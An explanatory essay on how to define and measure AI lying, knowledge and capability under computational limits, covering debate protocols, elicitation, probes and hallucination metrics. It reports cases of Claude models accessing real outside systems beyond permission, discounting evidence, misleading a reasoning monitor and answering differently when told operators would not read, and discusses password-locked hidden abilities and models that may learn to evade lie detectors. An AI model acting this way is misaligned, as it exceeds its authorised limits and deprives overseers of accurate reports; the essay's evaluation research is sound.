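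Wilful blindness is the closest match to the model that stops dividing. People are wilfully blind when they suspect an unwelcome truth and avoid confirming it, and *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) notes that they face heavier penalties than people who were innocently ignorant. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) cites a defamation case from a 2020 congressional campaign, in which the defendant kept accusing a man of having been dishonourably discharged from the military after he showed her an official document to the contrary. Because she failed to verify the document, one could infer that she had been wilfully blind.

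These categories can be restated in terms of computation:

| Category | What the system had worked out about its statement | What it did about checking |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | It is probably or certainly false | Needed no further check |
| Wilful blindness | There is a serious chance that it is false | Avoided a cheap check because of what it might show |
| Recklessness | There is a serious chance that it is false | Made the statement anyway, without a warning |
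| Negligence | Nothing against it | Skipped a check that a careful system would have made |
| Honest mistake | Nothing against it | Checked as much as the stakes justified |

A model with a credence of 0.59 that a number is prime may be reckless if it answers "prime" without mentioning the 41% chance that it is wrong. How serious this is depends on what the user will do with the answer.

An evaluator could distinguish wilful blindness from a real limit by offering a model the same check, requiring the same amount of computation, in two situations, one where an unwelcome result would spoil the model's plans and one where it would not. If the model runs the check only in the second situation, lack of computation does not explain why it skipped the check in the first. Perrier similarly argues that a company's decision not to run a cheap and fast search is a measurable choice, which could support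 a finding of wilful blindness.

To avoid a check because of what it might show, a system must have some suspicion about the result. But a model could learn in training to stop after four divisions simply because stopping there earned more reward. It would then skip the check out of habit, without suspecting anything. The table classes this as negligence at most, although the ignorance serves a purpose. Evans and colleagues' definition of an AI lie does cover it, since they count any false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit with little regard for truth. An evaluator who prefers the narrower definition can look for the habit across training by measuring whether the model checks less when the truth is unwelcome.

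The reply therefore works only if evaluators report the other categories alongside lies. If developers reward only a low count of lies, they create an incentive for models to avoid checking whether their statements are true.

### Models that discounted the evidence

A recent case shows how hard these categories are to apply. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth and found biased reasoning and recklessness, but no attempt to conceal what the models had done. This is the company's own assessment, and it has engaged the evaluation organisation METR to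 investigate independently.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Lack of ability does not seem to explain this. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised about 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the copies were asked directly whether the evidence was real.

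The model never tested systematically whether its environment was real, which Anthropic calls negligent. It also showed signs of recklessness. Researchers reran the model from a point before it had done any harm, with clearer evidence that the environment was real. It acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. It did stop pursuing its original plan when told unambiguously that it was dealing with the public internet.

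The model would thus have stopped if it had been certain, but it skipped the tests that could have made it certain. This resembles wilful blindness, but there is no evidence that it skipped them because of what they might reveal. It may instead have just kept doing what it was already doing. In reruns, a reminder of the permitted targets made it stop 90% of the time when that was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

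The other two models fit different categories. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded it was a replica. It stopped when it discovered the error, so its case looks more like a mistake, although it carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned this, which Anthropic judged reckless.

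Whether Mythos 5 lied is harder to settle. Its reasoning was not addressed to a listener, so nothing it wrote there was a lie, even if the model doubted it. The reasoning could still mislead, as it did when Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning and the monitor concluded from Mythos 5's that the environment was simulated. Anthropic itself had reported in July that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, and now regrets drawing such a strong conclusion from what they wrote.

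The best evidence of dishonesty comes from questions that researchers inserted into copies of the transcript. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This does not quite follow on a resource-bounded definition, because the model may have reconsidered between the answers. Comparing answers given to different audiences avoids this problem. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers described its reply as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic does not consider the effect large, but a shortage of computation is unlikely to explain it, because the evidence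 was the same in both conditions and only the audience differed.

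## Whose computational limit should count?

Whether a model lied can depend on what it had worked out, and what it knew can depend on how much computation an evaluator allows. Critics can object that this makes the verdict arbitrary, because someone has to choose the limit. For example, a model that calls 1591 prime counts as having known the factors if the limit is twelve divisions, but not if it is four.

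The objection came up in 2021, when the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan challenged others to learn everything the best go-playing program knows about go. Filan hoped the attempt would force people to work out what it means for a model to know something. A reader asked whether anyone who knew all this could play as well as the program. Filan imagined so, but with the complication that the program can do more computation than a person.

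Another reader replied that a program allowed to compute for longer doesn't have to know anything. The best go bot might be a short program that trains a strong player for a million years and then uses it. With no limit on computation, this program "knows" everything the trained player will know, although it starts with little more than the rules and a training method.

Filan suggested that a bot might know different things at different times. This avoids crediting the training program with a million years of results, but it makes knowledge unstable. KataGo, the best public go program at the time, assesses a position with a neural network and then searches through possible continuations. If the search finds a strong reply, KataGo knows something about the position that it did not know a moment earlier.

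Other readers proposed definitions that contain an unstated limit. One claimed to already know everything the bot knows, because the best move is whichever one leads to a win and the rest is just search. That is true only if search takes no computation. Another defined knowledge as having a mental model from which a fact can be "fairly easily" extracted, which sets a limit without saying what it is.

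At least four limits are available, and they suit different questions:

| Computation that counts | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| What the system performed | Had it reached the answer when it spoke? |
| What was available to it when it acted | Could it have avoided the mistake? |
| What the whole arrangement can do, with tools and copies | What could someone obtain by using it? |
| What the evaluator can do | What can people check and rely on? |

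### What the system did and what it had time for

Suppose a go program has a minute for each move. It plays after ten seconds and tells its opponent that the move is safe, but forty seconds of search would have found a refutation. If we count only the computation it performed, it did not know about the refutation, so it did not lie. If we count the whole minute, it could have known, and its engineers should ask why it stopped early. In cryptography, Pass similarly distinguishes what players could compute from what they do compute.

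Either limit solves the puzzle about the training program. A program that has only a minute to run can't train for a million years, so it doesn't know what the trained player would know. Its knowledge depends on how much time it has, as a person's does. In a five-minute game, a chess player may fail to find a winning move that they would easily find in a game played by post.

Counting only the computation a system performs has two drawbacks. An idle go program performs none but still seems to know the rules of go, so the limit has to include a small allowance for looking things up. A system could also escape blame by stopping early to avoid an unwelcome answer, unless evaluators treat deliberate ignorance as a separate fault.

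If a program is judged by the computation available to it, it also matters who set that limit. When an operator cuts the program's time from a minute to a second, the program can no longer avoid many mistakes that it could have avoided before. The operator may then be to blame for those mistakes, even if the program is not.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The limits can differ enormously for a system that uses many copies of a model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. They proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their groups. They produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly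 as much text as a million books.

The OpenAI researchers also shaped the work by giving different groups different versions of the problem. When nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that result. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Partway through, they replaced the model with a version with more training. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in a computer-checkable form and verify it.

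Did the underlying model know the answer before the agents started? An ideal reasoner would have known it, since it follows from the axioms of mathematics. But no copy of the model had derived it, and a single copy answering a question in 100,000 tokens would have written less than a millionth as much as the agents did. If a user had asked such a copy whether the equations can break down, it could honestly have answered "nobody knows". A confident "no" would not have been a lie, though it would have been wrong and perhaps reckless.

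Before the work began, the whole arrangement of agents, tools and people had at most the ability to find the proof, though it is a more tempting candidate for having known it. Even then, it is hard to say what had that ability, because the researchers were still making decisions and training the model during the search. This training makes OpenAI's arrangement a real but milder case of the joke about a go program that trains for a million years.

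The arrangement's limit is the right one for judging what a model makes possible. A regulator who wants to know whether criminals could use a model to design a weapon should consider what thousands of copies could do together, and need not decide which copies would know the design. The regulator must also separate the model's contribution from the rest of the arrangement's, since an arrangement that includes a weapons expert might succeed with any model. One way is to replace the model with a weaker one, keep everything else the same and see whether the arrangement still succeeds.

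Earlier work can also enter an arrangement without appearing in a count of its computation. OpenAI began after hearing a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize problems, of which Navier–Stokes is one, had been solved. The rumour gave no method, but it suggested that a search was worthwhile. It was about the work of the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that they had put all their drafts into Codex. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see this work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. The company thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If the data did help, the model started with part of the work done, and the 88 hours understate what the proof required.

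### Limits in money

Money is a convenient unit for an arrangement's limit, because a budget can cover models, tools and staff. OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, although the internal model may cost more or less to run.

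But prices fall quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) falls about 13-fold a year. If the same rate applied to this kind of research, $6.5 million of work would cost $500,000 after one year, about $38,000 after two and about $3,000 after three. The real figures could be very different, because Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, and falls faster for mathematics than for games.

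A fixed budget therefore covers more every year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. Under a limit of one cent a question, no model would have counted as able to reach this score at the start of the period, but at least one would have by the end.

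This does not show that any particular model came to know more, because the estimate compares the cheapest model available at each date. A claim about one model should preferably state the limit in tokens or arithmetic operations, which do not change with the market. A limit in dollars is more useful for a claim about risk, because criminals have budgets in dollars. Since prices change, evaluators should date any finding that a model cannot help criminals for $10,000, and repeat the test later.

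The cost of checking answers may fall more slowly than the cost of producing them. A reader's comment on Roodman and Bye's article notes that the cost of real work includes retries, verification and a person's approval, and the reader expects this total to fall much more slowly. If so, evaluators may increasingly have to judge work they could not afford to reproduce.

### How a weaker judge can check a stronger system

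An evaluator with little computation can sometimes check a claim that it could never work out itself. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look identical to her, and a system tells her that they are different colours. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the system can only guess, and its chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

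This is an interactive proof, in which a judge tests a more powerful prover with unpredictable questions. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a judge limited to polynomial time can use this method to check the answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The prover may need unlimited computation.

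Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method for AI safety in 2018. In debate, the judge instead relies on two systems that argue against each other. Suppose system A claims that a computation of a million steps ends in the number 7, and system B disagrees. The judge has time to check only one step. A states what the computation's memory contained at the halfway point, and B chooses the half that it thinks contains an error. They divide that half in the same way, and after twenty rounds only one step is left for the judge to check. If A's claim is false, B can always choose a half that contains an error, provided B can run the computation itself.

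Nayebi (2025) explains in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that debate with optimal play can also solve problems in PSPACE. If the judge can cross-examine the debaters, debate can solve problems in NEXP, a larger class whose proposed solutions may take exponential time to check. But Nayebi notes that these methods require mathematically precise questions. When the computation includes steps such as asking a person whether a summary is fair, the theorem IP = PSPACE no longer applies, because its proof depends on the exact form of every step. Debate also requires the person's judgements to be correct and unbiased.

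A later version, doubly-efficient debate, needs only limited computation from the honest debater. Nayebi objects that it leaves out many cases in which a system can reach an answer efficiently but cannot write out its steps in a reasonably short form that a person can check. For example, a Go program's assessment of a position may come from adding up thousands of features of the board, with no argument that a human player could follow.

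Nayebi's results concern how much communication people and AI systems need before they roughly agree about a task. Aaronson showed earlier that if two of them start with the same prior beliefs, the number of messages needn't grow with the size of the task. To agree within 0.1 with 95% probability, they need some constant times 2,000 messages. If their prior beliefs may differ, Nayebi's upper bound also includes a term proportional to the number of states the task could be in. A task described by 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion such states, far too many for a human judge.

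### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can fail even when the honest debater is as capable as its opponent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a debater splits a false claim into many smaller claims, only one of which is false, and neither side can feasibly find the false one.

The paper's example, which comes from Beth Barnes, is testing whether a number is prime. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two secret primes, and A claims it is prime. A divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false, because one range contains the smaller prime. To find that range, B would have to learn something about the factors that nobody knows how to compute. B may know that the number is composite, because there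 is a fast test for that, but it loses the debate if it has to identify A's false claim. For this question, B could instead show the judge the result of that test, but many questions have no such shortcut.

The example also complicates the definition of a lie. If A has run the fast test, it knows that its main claim is false, so making that claim to convince the judge is a lie. But from A's point of view, each of the 1,000 smaller claims has about a 99.9% chance of being true. If a lie must be a statement the speaker considers less than 50% likely to be true, none of them is a lie, even though together they imply something A knows to be false. An evaluator who checks A's statements one at a time will miss the dishonesty in the argument.

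In prover-estimator debate, B gives each smaller claim a probability, here 0.999, and does not have to find the flaw. These probabilities imply that one of the 1,000 claims is false on average, so the judge has no reason to accept A's conclusion. A can object that a probability is too high or too low, but it has no good objection because it cannot tell the false claim from the true ones either. A might obfuscate again when defending a smaller claim, but with q smaller claims, this can shift B's probability by at most 1/q², or one in a million here. Even if all 1,000 probabilities were wrong by that much, the errors would add up to only one in a thousand. The method is therefore best suited to arguments whose conclusions do not depend on very small differences in probability.

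*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another debate protocol and reviews what the earlier ones achieve. The original protocol works for debaters with unlimited computation, but obfuscated arguments defeat it when the debaters are equally powerful and limited. Doubly-efficient debate works for limited debaters but solves a narrower class of problems. The paper also mentions a 2026 construction for computations that consult an outside source, such as a human judge. One case it covers is a computation whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the source's answers are wrong. This weakens the assumption that the judge is always right, but only for such computations.

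The evaluator's limit is therefore a good guide to which of a system's claims people can safely rely on, but it is a poor definition of what the system knows, because a better protocol or a faster judge can change the result without any change to the system. Filan's challenge has the same problem, since a person who fails to learn what a go program knows may have reached a human limit, not the limit of the program's knowledge. Some readers thought that a system able to answer any question about the program's knowledge would be a more realistic goal than teaching all of it to one person.

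### Is a stated limit arbitrary?

An evaluator with a definite question has a reason to choose one of the four limits over the others, but someone still has to choose a number. Defenders of resource-bounded definitions can reply that this number, if stated, is no more arbitrary than a significance level. Scientists often accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. The 5% is a convention, but readers who know it can interpret the result and ask for a stricter test.

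The comparison supports choosing the limit before seeing the results. A developer who chooses it afterwards can make a model seem ignorant by setting it just below the amount of computation the model needs, much as a researcher can make a weak result look strong by relaxing the standard.

In other ways, the comparison with confidence levels is too generous to computational limits. A 5% level means the same thing in a drug trial as in a physics experiment, but "twelve divisions" means nothing for a system that factors by another method, and 100,000 tokens may achieve much more with one model than with another. A confidence level also describes the strength of the evidence, so researchers' choice of level doesn't affect whether a drug works. The computational limit is part of the claim itself, so changing it can change whether a model knows the factors of 1591.

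A closer comparison is the boiling point of water, which is 100°C at sea level and about 70°C on top of Everest. A boiling point is incomplete without a pressure, but it isn't arbitrary. Similarly, "the model can find the factors of 1591 with twelve divisions" is a fact about the model.

Evaluators can often report such facts without choosing a limit, by giving the smallest budget at which a system succeeds. Reporting results at several budgets is safer, because more computation does not always help. For example, when Gekhman and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with filler, its accuracy on one set of questions fell once the filler became too long.

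The exact limit matters little when working out an answer takes far longer than looking it up. A system that has stored the factors of RSA-896 can print them in seconds, while finding them took about 30 GPU-years. Any limit between a minute and a year on one processor would separate a system that has the factors from one that would have to search for them with the same method. But if doubling the limit would change the verdict, the evaluator should say so. A court or regulator may still need a yes or no, and must then set the limit by weighing the harm of missing a danger or a lie against the harm of a false accusation.

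## What does each definition do to an evaluation?

We can see how much the choice of definition matters by scoring one set of test results under each. In this invented test, a dealer in used machinery gives a model the service records of every machine on sale and has it answer customers' questions, such as how many hours a pump has run since its last overhaul. The dealer's instructions pressure the model to close sales. The model makes 40 false statements that favour a sale, and in each case the right answer follows from the records.

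The testers then look for the right answers. When they remove the pressure and ask again, the model gets 10 right at once. When they also let it reason for a long time, it gets 8 more. For 6 of the rest, a probe finds the right answer in the model's activations, although the model never gives it. No method finds the other 16. Assuming that the model wanted customers to believe all 40 statements, the number of lies depends on what counts as its belief:

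| What counts as the model's belief | Lies | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| What it answers at once without pressure | 10 | 25% |
| What it answers without pressure after long reasoning | 18 | 45% |
| What it answers or a probe finds | 24 | 60% |
| What an ideal reasoner would conclude | 40 | 100% |

A behavioural test that compared answers with and without pressure would give the 25% figure. Resource-bounded definitions with different limits give the 45% and 60% figures, and an ideal-rationality definition gives the 100%.

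The 10 immediate answers are the best evidence of lying, because the model needed little computation to give them and only the pressure had changed. A developer would conclude that pressure makes the model dishonest, and would change its training or forbid such instructions. A regulator could reasonably call these statements lies. But anyone who counted only these 10, or 25%, as lies would attribute the other 30 to poor accuracy, though some of those may be lies too.

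Whether the next 8 are lies depends on what the model had worked out before it spoke. Suppose its logs show that in 3 of them it had already found the right number while talking to the customer. If belief depends on the work done, the model told 13 lies, or 32.5%. It made the other 5 errors because it stopped too soon, and the developer can probably prevent those by giving it more time. A regulator might still blame the dealer for them if the dealer cut the model's reasoning to save money.

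The 6 answers that only the probe finds are harder to use. A number of hours has many possible values, so the probe is unlikely to have been right 6 times by luck. If the questions had been yes-or-no, guessing would have got about 11 of the 22 remaining statements right, so 6 would have been no better than chance. Cooney and colleagues distinguish using lie detectors alongside other auditing tools, which requires only a moderately reliable signal, from using them to support confident claims about what a model believes, which they think is well out of reach for current methods. A developer should therefore investigate these 6 statements, but a regulator should not punish anyone based on the probe alone.

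A developer who accepted the 100% figure might try to remove all 40 false statements by training the model to be honest. That training would not fix errors the model made because it could not work out the answer, which may include all of the last 16. The figure also depends on how much the records contain. If the dealer added documents that implied more answers, some of the model's honest mistakes would count as lies, even if its answers stayed the same.

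The choice of definition can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival model makes 40 false statements in the same test. Without pressure, it answers 14 of those questions correctly at once and 1 more after long reasoning, and the probe finds none. If only immediate answers count as knowledge, 35% of the rival's false statements are lies, compared with 25% for the first model, so the rival ranks as less honest. It ranks as more honest when answers reached after long reasoning also count, because the shares are then 37.5% for the rival and 45% for the first model.

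### Errors that each definition invites

The same choice affects tests of what a model knows and what it wants. The table gives the most likely error in each case.

| Claim about | Behavioural definition | Ideal-rationality definition | Resource-bounded definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Misses an ability that the model does not show | Credits the model with everything its information implies | Becomes out of date when budgets grow |
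| Goals | Mistakes incompetence for harmlessness | Mistakes an error for a preference | Mistakes a hidden ability for a real limit |
| Deception | Calls an honest error deceit if it benefits the system | Calls every error deceit if the right answer was derivable | Misses ignorance that the model chose |

Suppose testers give an agent an opportunity to copy customers' records to an outside server. The agent tries to, but it gets the command wrong and copies nothing. Testers who record only outcomes will conclude that the agent is harmless. An observer who assumes the agent is ideally rational will conclude that it didn't want the records, since an ideal agent that wanted them would have written the command correctly. The next version of the model may have the same goal and more skill. To notice the danger, testers have to compare what the agent attempted with what it was able to do.

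As for growing budgets, a model's failure to plan a fraud within 100,000 tokens is no longer reassuring once criminals can afford a million.

### How scores change with effort

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do or knows, for example by prompting, sampling, fine-tuning or probing. A low score may show only that the testers did too little elicitation. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have often brought out unsuspected abilities in models, sometimes long after the models were released.

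More reasoning helps with some tasks much more than others. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a page of results from a firm that tests AI models, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 44 for factual recall at its "high" reasoning effort setting and 43 at the next higher setting. Recall may improve a lot when a model starts to reason, as Gekhman and colleagues found, but these scores suggest that reasoning beyond a certain point adds little.

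The software that runs a test, known as a harness, can matter far more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unfamiliar rules. Willison reports 62.7% with the benchmark's default harness, and describes another harness that keeps the model's reasoning between requests so it can reuse earlier work. An evaluator who saw only the lower score would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

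Testers can also let a model try many times. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly miss the ability, but 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of including a success. More attempts help little when the model almost never produces the right answer. In the hidden-knowledge experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. On questions about who wrote a book, one model's last 200 samples mostly repeated earlier answers or added very unlikely ones. The new answers had a combined probability of only 0.003.

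Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to test for dangerous abilities. Developers can prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was not trained to refuse requests, and reuse it to test for many abilities. Or they can fine-tune the model on the particular dangerous task.

Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, then compared ways to elicit the ability without it. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model worked examples or writing the start of its reply worked fairly well, but adjusting its activations did not. These models may differ from one that learns to hide an ability by itself, but the result is a good reason to include fine-tuning in a serious test.

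### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal hidden ones. If a model can do a dangerous task only after fine-tuning, the testers may have created the ability rather than found it.

One way to tell is to limit how much the training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports experiments that trained only a few randomly chosen parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. For example, if a model scored 40% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, the smaller change could raise its score to 60% and the larger one to 78%.

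A hundred parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. That is too little to store many new facts, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. The 95% figure is weaker evidence, because 10,000 parameters could hold several pages of text.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead measure how much a model learns from its training examples. They use its surprise at each right answer, in bits, as in the definition of usable information:

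excess description length = total surprise at the training answers − (number of training examples × average surprise at new answers after training)

The total adds up the model's loss, in bits, on each training answer, measured before the model trains on that example. It therefore equals the number of bits needed to send the answers to someone who has the questions and an identical copy of the model, and who trains that copy in the same way. Subtracting the loss that would remain after training leaves what the model learned that also applies to new questions.

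Suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both begin by guessing, with an average surprise of 1 bit, and both finish at 0.1 bits. The first reaches 0.1 bits after 5 examples, so its excess description length is 5 × 0.9, or 4.5 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 0.55 bits during training, so its excess description length is 1,000 × 0.45, or 450 bits. Accuracy before and after training would not distinguish the models, but the difference in excess description length suggests that training brought out an ability the first model already had and taught that ability to the second.

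A few examples can be enough for elicitation because they show the model which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?" A model might answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example would show it which kind of answer the user wants. Teaching usually takes more examples because the model has to see every part of the task. If a task requires 50 separate facts and each example contains one of them at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to cover them all.

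A low value of the measure suggests elicitation only if performance improved a lot, because training on random answers also gives a value near 0, as there is nothing general to learn. The value also depends on the training method. Learning to put answers in the required format can look like gaining an ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answers themselves. A new ability that matters for 1% of questions has little effect on the total, even if that ability is dangerous.

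*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach similar performance, and sometimes a single example was enough to elicit the capability. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

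The type of training does not determine whether it elicits a capability or creates one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that imitating good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own, while training by reward may only make existing behaviour more common. The paper defines elicitation as making "already accessible behaviors" more likely. Whether a behaviour is accessible depends on how many attempts or how much reasoning the model is allowed, so this distinction also needs a stated limit on attempts or reasoning.

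For judging risk, the amount of training needed to bring out an ability may matter more than whether we call that training elicitation or teaching. If five examples unlock a dangerous ability, almost anyone who can fine-tune the model can unlock it. The number of examples is then a resource limit, like a number of tokens.

Elicitation by fine-tuning shows less about whether a model lied. Suppose the testers train the machinery dealer's model on solved questions about other machines, and it then answers 12 of the remaining 16 questions correctly. The new answers show at most what the model could have worked out, not what it believed when it spoke to the customers.

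### What a guessing rate can show

Many published figures on honesty are purely behavioural. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 factual questions that models must answer from memory. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than giving a wrong answer. The guessing rate, which the researchers call the hallucination rate, leaves out the questions that the model answers correctly:

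guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

GPT-6.2 Astra has a guessing rate of 59% at maximum reasoning effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports guessing rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5.

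These figures show that when GPT-6.2 Astra fails to find the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one, despite the instruction to decline if unsure. Argon rarely does this. But GPT-6.2 Astra isn't necessarily less honest. A wrong answer counts as guessing whether the model is sure of it or gives it a credence of 0.2, though the model disregards the instruction only in the second case. An openly hedged guess would apparently count too, because the grader treats a question as declined only if the model gives no answer.

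A model can also lower its guessing rate, and so look better, by declining questions it could answer correctly. A model that declines every question gets 0%. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list is 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B.

The chance that a model's answer is wrong depends on how much the model knows as well as on its guessing rate. In results from September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an accuracy of 63% and a guessing rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 50% and 15% for Argon. Out of 100 questions, GPT-6 Astra would get 63 right and about 19 wrong, while Argon would get 50 right and 7 or 8 wrong. Leaving aside partly right answers, about 23% of GPT-6 Astra's answers would be wrong, compared with 13% of Argon's. GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate is more than three times Argon's, but its answers are less than twice as likely to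 be wrong.

To tell whether a wrong answer was dishonest, testers would need evidence of how likely the model thought the answer was to be true when it gave it. They could ask the model for a probability or, as the MASK test does, repeat the question to see whether its answers agree. If the model was guessing but stated its answer confidently, that would be closer to recklessness than to lying.

### What an evaluation report would have to state

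Under a resource-bounded definition, readers can interpret a finding only if the report gives three pieces of information:

- **Budget.** This covers the number of tokens the model could use, the tools and harness, the number of attempts and the rule for combining them. If a model has an 80% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row and a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Any limit in money also needs a date.
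- **Extraction method.** The report should say whether the testers used prompts, fine-tuning or a probe, what the method had to work with, and how often it gives false alarms. Small details can change the result. One earlier study reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the published code set the probe's threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it.
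- **Control for teaching.** To check that the method did not supply the answer itself, the testers should also apply it where the knowledge is absent. They could fine-tune a similar model that lacks the background knowledge, or train the same kind of probe on the raw input instead of the activations.

A claim about lying also requires evidence that the model was trying to mislead someone. For the machinery dealer's model, a full report might read: "The model made 40 false statements. Without sales pressure, it corrected 10 within 50 tokens and 8 more within 20,000. Its logs show that it had found the right answer to 3 of those 8 before it made the false statements. A linear probe found the answers to 6 others, while a similar probe on the text of the records found none." Readers could then apply their own definition of a lie.

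### Cost, comparability and gaming

Such reports would be expensive to produce. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, running one version of the firm's nine-test index on the model cost $3,013.30 and produced 42 million tokens. Repeating the index ten times at each of five budgets could cost up to about $150,000, before any fine-tuning or probing. Cost already limits research. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact by how a model handles every wording of a question, but tested only one because the experiment was already so expensive. Outside evaluators may also lack access to a model's weights or activations, so they may be unable to use the stronger methods.

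Testers could reduce the work by doing the full analysis only where it could change a decision. They could start with a quick behavioural test, then examine more closely the failures that would matter most if they were lies or hidden abilities.

Results are also hard to compare between models, since "maximum effort" doesn't give each model the same budget. In the September results, GPT-6 Astra and Argon had the same overall score on Artificial Analysis's index. GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Argon used 62,000, so a limit in tokens would favour GPT-6 Astra. But Argon cost $1.99 per task and GPT-6 Astra $3.26, so a limit in dollars would favour Argon. Argon was cheaper only because of a temporary discount, without which it would have cost $3.98 per task.

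Changing the test can affect a score more than changing the model. Argon's guessing rate was 15% in September and 4% in October, after Artificial Analysis had updated its questions. Developers' own figures may differ even more. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% on launch day, saying it had made fixes so that users could make meaningful comparisons. Artificial Analysis gave the same model 51% on a different test, so both companies' figures may be correct. A regulator who set a maximum of 5% without naming a test would achieve very little.

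Developers also have reasons to improve a model's score without improving the model. If regulators rewarded a low guessing rate, developers could train models to decline more questions. They would have less reason to do this if the score also counted right answers. The main AA-Omniscience score counts them by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, but it also rewards a model for guessing whenever the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

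Probes create a similar problem, because a developer who trains a model until a probe stops detecting lies may have taught it to lie in ways the probe misses. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models against the detectors but consider doing so an important next step. An evaluator could keep some detectors out of training and use them only for the final test.

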